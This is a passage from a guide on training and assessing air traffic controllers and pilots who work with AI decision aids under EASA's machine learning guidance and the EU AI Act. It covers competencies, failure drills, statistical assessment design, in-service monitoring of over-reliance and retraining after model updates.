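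A limit on handback time needs to state the percentage of handbacks that must meet it, because an average hides the slowest people, whose times varied enormously in the driving studies described earlier. The test also needs enough trials. If every trial succeeds, an applicant needs 59 to be 95% confident that at least 95% of handbacks meet the limit, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. With one failure, the applicant needs 93. The calculation assumes independent trials, so 59 handbacks by three controllers would be much weaker evidence than one handback by each of 59 controllers.

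The concept of operations includes "The controller can state the next action" because a controller could press the acceptance button for five flights in ten seconds without knowing where any of them was going.

The training entry lists the abilities a controller has to demonstrate and the conditions for demonstrating them, so the applicant can leave the choice of course to the training organisation. The entry should also reflect the experience of the controllers who took part in the trials. If they were all experienced volunteers who had spent weeks with the prototype, the 80-second figure applies to controllers with that background, and the applicant has to either assume the same experience in service or repeat the trial with newer staff.

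## Turning the concept of operations into operator training

In the conflict-resolution example, one line of the concept of operations describes a controller who has handled 13 aircraft in storms without the assistant in the past six months. The developer writes this line about controllers it may never meet. The line is true only if the air traffic service provider puts each controller through such a session and repeats it at least every six months. The organisation that operates the system therefore has to ensure that its operators have the expertise expected under CO-01.

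The display does not show that the claim has become false. The assistant would still start handing back its flights on time, but the 80 seconds allowed for the handback are based on a controller with recent practice. A provider in a region with few winter storms could have a whole unit out of practice by March, even though every controller still holds a valid licence.

### What EASA asks of developers and operating organisations

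EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02) divides the work between the developer and the organisation that uses the system. A training manager could easily skip the developer's share because it is in the chapter on ethics, next to objectives on carbon emissions and aircraft noise. EASA based that chapter on an EU expert group's checklist for trustworthy AI, which includes effects on work and skills.

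Under Objective ET-07, the applicant identifies the new skills that operators will need and closes any gaps in their training. EASA suggests comparing past working practice with what the system will require. Operators then learn the new skills through theory and practical exercises, followed by mentoring on the job. Under ET-08, the applicant assesses the risk that operators will lose existing skills and provides ways to maintain those skills, such as practice in a controlled environment. EASA expects an evaluation of these skills at the end of the programme, and stricter measures at Level 2B than at 2A. Under ET-05, operators must also know that they are working with an AI and whether it records personal data about them.

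Two provisions set out the operating organisation's part. Under ORG-07, it adapts its training to AI by defining the competencies each group of users needs and changing the syllabus to match. Under ORG-08, it ensures that operators' licences and certificates account for AI. This is hard for an airline to do because aviation authorities issue pilots' licences, and EASA gives no means of compliance for ORG-08. Until the licensing rules change, an airline can probably do no more than keep its own record of AI training and check it before assigning a pilot to an aircraft that has the system.

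EASA also wants awareness training for everyone in the organisation, including top management, initially and at intervals. The topics are basic concepts of AI, the capabilities and levels of AI-based systems, human factors (including explainability), AI-to-AI interfaces, ethics-based assessment, safety management, information security, and anything else relevant to the post. Instructors, examiners, regulators and inspectors should receive awareness training too. EASA doesn't set a number of hours for any of this training. It links the awareness programme to ORG-06, which is about audits, so its cross-references seem to be one number out.

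These topics would suit a manager deciding whether to buy a system, but they would leave a controller unprepared, because none of them covers the errors of a particular product. EASA partly recognises this by asking for elements specific to the device or environment. Physicians in the Pakistani trial of ChatGPT still did worse when some of its recommendations were wrong, despite having had 20 hours of AI-literacy training.

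Instructors also need more than awareness, because they have to make the assistant fail on demand, and a good assistant rarely fails by itself. The developer therefore has to supply scripted errors that the simulator can play, and the simulator has to run the same version of the model as the control room. Neither requirement is in EASA's provisions, so a provider should put both in the purchase contract.

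### Duties under the EU AI Act

Three articles of the EU's AI Act affect operator training. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026, rewrote one of them and postponed the other two.

Article 4, on AI literacy, has been rewritten. It used to require providers and deployers (the organisations that use an AI system) to ensure that their staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, with regard to people's knowledge and experience and the context of use, but they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. Lawmakers said the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez cited the old standard in Halldale's article on EASA's proposal, so training departments that rely on such summaries may be working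 from the earlier text.

Article 14, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires designers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. These abilities would make good chapter headings for a course, although the duty falls on the designer.

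Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the task. The 2026 regulation left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. Both will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products regulated by the other EU laws listed in Annex I.

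#### Why aviation comes under Article 108

A hospital that uses a high-risk diagnostic device will come under both articles, because the EU's medical device rules are in Section A of Annex I. The Commission may relax Article 14, among others, for Section A products whose own laws protect people equally well. It cannot relax Article 26 this way, so the hospital will need trained overseers either way. An AI system in a European nuclear control room could come under Annex III, which includes safety components in the supply of electricity.

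Civil aviation is in Section B, together with road vehicles, marine equipment and, since July, machinery. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Articles 4, 14 and 26 are not among them. Article 108, which does apply, requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules. The EU did this so that the Act would not interfere with aviation's existing authorities and approval procedures. Otherwise, a developer might need approval for the same cockpit system from two bodies applying different standards.

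The 2026 regulation requires the Commission to consider the AI Act's requirements when it writes rules concerning AI safety components under seven more articles of the civil aviation regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a commentary on the amendments, calls this change narrower than the one for machinery, and the regulation describes it as a technical correction. It may still be useful for training, because some of the seven articles are in the parts on aircrew and air traffic controllers.

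The instruction covers only the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. That section includes Article 14, so the designer's duty to make oversight possible reaches aviation through EASA's rules. The deployer's duty to appoint trained overseers does not, because it is in Article 26, in the next section. Pilots and controllers must already meet licensing standards far more detailed than Article 26, but EASA has not yet adapted them to AI.

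Read literally, Article 4 of the Act requires an airline to support the AI literacy of office staff who draft letters with a chatbot, but not of pilots who fly with a high-risk virtual co-pilot. This result is odd, and the airline would be wise to train the pilots first.

### What is missing from the training rules

In Issue 02, EASA expects changes to the EU's Aircrew Regulation, most of them concerning AI as a teaching tool. The rules derive from requirements that aviation authorities drafted almost two decades before Issue 02, and they are written for classroom lessons, computer-based courses and simulators. EASA expects changes to definitions, the description of teaching methods, the credit given for AI-based training, and how training organisations handle data. It advises starting with ground lessons and simulator tasks.

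None of this specifies what a pilot must learn to work with an AI. EASA adds that the Aircrew Regulation is not meant for certifying products, so the AI framework will have to connect to it in a proportionate way. The second rule proposal, which has not yet appeared, would be the place to set out both the pilot training requirements and the connection to the Aircrew Regulation.

In Halldale's article, Mitchell argues that the most important task for schools adopting AI will be to teach the three general AI levels. He suggests concentrating on Level 1 for now because, by his account, EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035. That is reasonable advice for a school buying its first AI tools, but a cadet who starts training this year will be in mid-career in 2035 and will need to be able to fly and make judgements unaided, whatever AI level the aircraft has by then.

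The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' associations, wants people to remain the only decision-makers and warns against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority. Under that principle, collaboration as EASA defines it could not exist, so operators would not need training in it. The ECA also points out that an AI system may stop giving answers at the limits of its design domain, or make up an answer without telling the operator, which is a strong argument for failure drills at any level of teaming.

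The ECA also wants the data that pilots generate at work to be protected from punitive and commercial use, and it wants collective consent before anyone uses the data. A training department that wants to learn from operations how well its courses work will need this data, so it has an interest in reaching that agreement early. Nobody in the article proposes a number of training hours or a pass mark for working with AI.

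### From tasks to a syllabus

An organisation can analyse the work without waiting for the rules. The best place to start is a degraded scenario from the concept of operations, because the hardest tasks occur there. In the scenario for the cooperative version of the assistant, the data link fails while flight A is on a heading the assistant chose.

Most of the controller's actions look familiar, such as calling a flight by radio, confirming its heading and clearing it back to its route. The new skill is reconstructing the plan behind those actions, as ET-07's comparison with past practice shows. A controller who turned flight A personally remembers why it is on that heading and when it should return, but one who accepted the assistant's solution two minutes ago, among several others, has to work this out from a list.

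A competency is an ability that someone can observe and judge against a standard. "Understands data link failures" is too vague to judge, but an instructor can use "with up to six unfinished turns on the list, names the most urgent flight and its next clearance within ten seconds" directly in a simulator session. The six turns and ten seconds are invented, and a provider would take its own figures from trials.

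The training department then compares each competency with what controllers already learn and do.

| Ability needed in the scenario | Controllers today | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clear a flight back to its route by radio | Do this constantly | The skill may fade once the assistant sends most clearances, so it belongs in unaided practice |
| Pick out the most urgent unfinished turn from a list | Never need to | New skill for the simulator |
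| Know that the assistant still shows conflicts after the failure but sends nothing | Cannot know this | New knowledge for the classroom, then a drill |
| Agree who warns the next sector | Do this with a planner | One joint exercise with the new alert |

The first row, which ET-08 covers, raises a problem with EASA's rule that measures against skill loss should be stricter at 2B than at 2A. In this example, the cooperative assistant detects every conflict, while the collaborative one detects conflicts only for the flights it holds, at most five. A collaborating controller therefore still searches for conflicts all day, whereas a cooperating controller only checks the assistant's findings and will probably lose the skill of detecting conflicts sooner. A provider should base its unaided practice on the tasks that people stop doing, and use the AI level only as a first guess.

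The new material can often fit into existing forms of training. EU rules provide for conversion training when a controller's working environment changes. For a new airliner, the manufacturer proposes a minimum syllabus for pilots' type training and EASA approves it, so the developer's assumptions about pilots could become part of a binding course. No equivalent process exists for conflict probes and similar tools for controllers, so the provider has to obtain the developer's assumptions itself.

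### Latent explainability

Training gives operators what EASA calls latent explainability, an understanding of the system that lets them work out during the operation why it did something. Suppose the assistant turns flight A behind flight B although a climb would have been shorter. A controller who learned in training that the assistant rarely climbs heavily loaded aircraft can infer the reason in a moment, without opening the assistant's explanation. This matters most in an emergency, when there is no time to read an explanation.

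However, the operator makes the inference, and the system cannot correct it. The assistant may have turned flight A because it had an outdated altitude for flight B. The controller's explanation would then be plausible but wrong, and would discourage the controller from checking. Operators who know a system well may be more prone to this mistake than newcomers, because they can more easily think of a reason for what it did.

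One way to teach this is to have trainees predict the assistant's proposals. The instructor shows 20 traffic situations, the trainees write down what they expect the assistant to propose, and then they see what it actually proposes. The assistant should be wrong in several of them, so that trainees learn to check the radar picture when a proposal surprises them. A lecture on neural networks would help much less, because knowing how a network learns doesn't help anyone predict what this assistant will do with two aircraft climbing toward each other.

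EASA also suggests telling operators how their organisation has customised the system. If one control centre sets the assistant to prioritise turns and another sets it to prioritise level changes, a controller who moves between them may misread its suggestions unless told about the difference.

### Procedures for warnings from the system

Objective EXP-18 requires the operator's training and instructions to include procedures for warnings that the inputs are outside the ODD or that the model's confidence in its output is low. Under EXP-19, operators must also receive information about unsafe operating conditions early enough to act on it.

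Each possible message needs its own response. For the conflict assistant in its advisory version, the procedures could be these:

- **Low confidence in a suggestion.** The controller solves the conflict without the assistant. Taking the next suggestion on the list is no solution, because it relies on the same doubtful prediction.
- **Outside the domain.** The suggestions disappear, the controller continues alone, and the planner reduces the incoming traffic if the sector has more aircraft than one person can handle unaided.
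- **Monitor unavailable.** The controller treats this as outside the domain.

The messages may need rewording for controllers. A monitor checks the inputs of the learned component, so its raw message might be about the rate of climb of one aircraft or the age of a radar position. The controller needs to know which flights the message affects and whether the other suggestions are still usable. If the developer leaves the raw wording on the display, the training department would have to teach controllers a vocabulary they use nowhere else.

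EXP-18 covers only problems that the monitors detect, so the course also needs drills in which the output is wrong and no warning appears.

### Assessing operators in the simulator

EASA considers reliance on a system to be over-reliance when the operator can no longer oversee it. ET-02 requires developers to verify in their tests that operators keep this ability. Assessors can apply the same criterion to individual operators by planting a wrong solution and checking whether the controller cancels it in time.

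However, a short test provides little evidence about one person's performance. The concept of operations requires at least 95% of handbacks to end within 80 seconds. The table compares a controller who meets that standard with one who succeeds only 70% of the time, assuming that handbacks are independent.

| Test | A 95% controller passes | A 70% controller passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 handbacks, none late | 77% of the time | 17% |
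| 10 handbacks, at most one late | 91% | 15% |
| 20 handbacks, at most two late | 92% | 4% |

A test of five handbacks would fail almost a quarter of the good controllers and pass one in six of the weak ones. A test of twenty would separate the two groups well, but it would take more than three hours at ten minutes per exercise. A provider might give most controllers ten handbacks, and ten more to anyone who is late on two or three of the first set.

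To check that the controller can also state the next action for each flight, the assessor could ask after the clock stops, or pause the exercise and turn off the display.

### A training plan for each level

The next table continues the conflict example for the executive controller. "E" marks a type of exercise supported by an experiment described earlier, and "J" marks a judgement. Every number in the table is a judgement, even in entries marked "E".

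| Element | None (1B) | Cooperation (2A) | Collaboration (2B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 2 hours of theory and 4 in the simulator, where the trainee finds a solution before seeing the suggestions (J) | 3 hours of theory and 9 in the simulator, where the trainee says what the assistant should send, then checks the message (J) | 4 hours of theory and 20 in the simulator, where the trainee exchanges plans with the assistant (E) and hands flights over with fixed phrases (J) |
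| Failure drills | Wrong suggestions and missed conflicts (E), without an announcement (J) | As for none (E, J), plus a data link failure with unfinished turns (J) | As for cooperation (E, J), plus late and sudden handbacks, and cases in which the assistant is right and the trainee is wrong (J) |
| Unaided practice | One hour a week with the assistant off (J) | Two hours a week with the assistant off, and 13 aircraft in storms in the simulator (J) | One hour a week with the assistant off, and 13 aircraft in storms in the simulator (J) |
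| Assessment | 10 planted errors, at most one accepted (J) | 10 planted errors, at most one not cancelled in time, and one data link failure (J) | 10 handbacks of five flights, at most one late, with the next actions stated, and 10 planted errors (J) |
| Recurrence | Drills and assessment once a year (J) | Every six months (J) | Every six months, with an extra handback drill halfway between (J) |

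Few entries are marked "E", and the experiments behind them took place in settings fairly different from a control room. The process-control simulations support practising with an aid's errors, and they are also the reason for including both wrong suggestions and missed conflicts. The evidence for exchanging plans comes from simulated drone teams in which a person played the AI.

The unannounced drills carry a "J" because the study of airline pilots in unexpected emergencies did not test whether unannounced practice improves their responses. Such practice probably helps, and it costs nothing extra. The research on fading skills shows a large loss after a year without practice, which supports intervals shorter than a year for skills no longer in daily use, but it does not show whether six months is better than three.

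The 24 hours for collaboration match EASA's 2014 proposal for multi-pilot crew resource management, the nearest existing course on sharing work with a partner. The proposal is a convenient benchmark, but it doesn't prove that 24 hours are enough. A unit with 60 controllers would need 1,200 hours of simulator time for the collaboration course, or 200 days on one simulator at six hours a day. A provider that discovers this a month before the launch will be tempted to shorten the course, so the calculation should be part of the purchasing decision.

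The planner, whose entry is "none", needs a much shorter course. It should cover the alerts the planner has to confirm, the warnings to neighbouring sectors, and which flights the assistant may be directing, because their paths can change without the executive controller saying anything.

The mentoring that EASA asks for under ET-07 comes after the simulator training. A mentor beside the controller during live traffic can see habits that a test misses, such as accepting a solution while still talking to another aircraft.

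### Monitoring in service

Under Objective SA-03, an applicant defines target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for the continuous safety assessment, to make sure that its design assumptions hold. Under ORG-03, an operating organisation collects and analyses in-service data. Both activities can cover the assumptions about people as well as the accuracy of the model, which is their more familiar use.

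Counting the errors missed on the job will not show whether an individual controller is still checking the assistant's solutions. Suppose, as another invented example, that the cooperative assistant proposes 20 solutions an hour and one in 2,000 is wrong. A controller who works 1,000 hours a year at the position sees 20,000 solutions, of which ten are wrong, so it could take years to find out that this controller has stopped checking. The ten planted errors in one assessment give a controller as many chances to catch an error as a year of work does, which is also a good reason to repeat the drills.

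Controllers' behaviour before they accept a solution is more informative, so the provider could record how long they look at it and whether they open the details. If the typical viewing time falls from eight seconds to two over a summer, most controllers have probably stopped checking, even if nothing has gone wrong. The provider could then bring the next drills forward or find out why the checks have become so short. The cause may be heavier traffic, in which case training would not give controllers more time.

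Managers could misuse these records. If they discipline individuals for fast acceptances, controllers will wait eight seconds before pressing the button, and the measure will be useless. This is a practical reason for the protection the ECA demands. The provider could report results only for a whole unit, and show individual results only to the controller concerned and an instructor.

Operators also notice weaknesses that do not appear in the data. Under ORG-05, EASA wants a process for end users and others to report vulnerabilities, risks or bias in the system. These reports should go to both the developer and the training department, because a newly discovered error is good material for the next drill.

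### Revising the course when the system changes

Certified systems are not allowed to keep learning in service, so developers retrain the model offline. EASA told Halldale that the new version is then introduced through a controlled and documented change. The provider can therefore use each update to check whether the operator training still fits.

Some changes alter the operator's task directly. Suppose an update allows the collaborative assistant to hold seven flights instead of five. By the earlier calculation, a handback would take 104 seconds instead of 80, and the margin before the sector breaks its limit would shrink from 40 seconds to 16. The time limit in the assessment, the handback drills and the entry in the concept of operations would all have to change, and the provider should repeat the trials before accepting the update.

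Controllers may need retraining for a new version of the system even when every limit stays the same. If the old version mostly proposed turns and the new one often proposes climbs, the controllers' latent knowledge is out of date, and they will either distrust good proposals or invent reasons for bad ones. The errors planted in earlier drills may also be ones that the new version no longer makes. A provider could run a month of recorded traffic through both versions and use the situations in which their proposals differ for the briefing and the next set of drills. A briefing may be enough if there are only a handful of these situations, but if there are hundreds, the new version behaves so differently that controllers need most of the course again.
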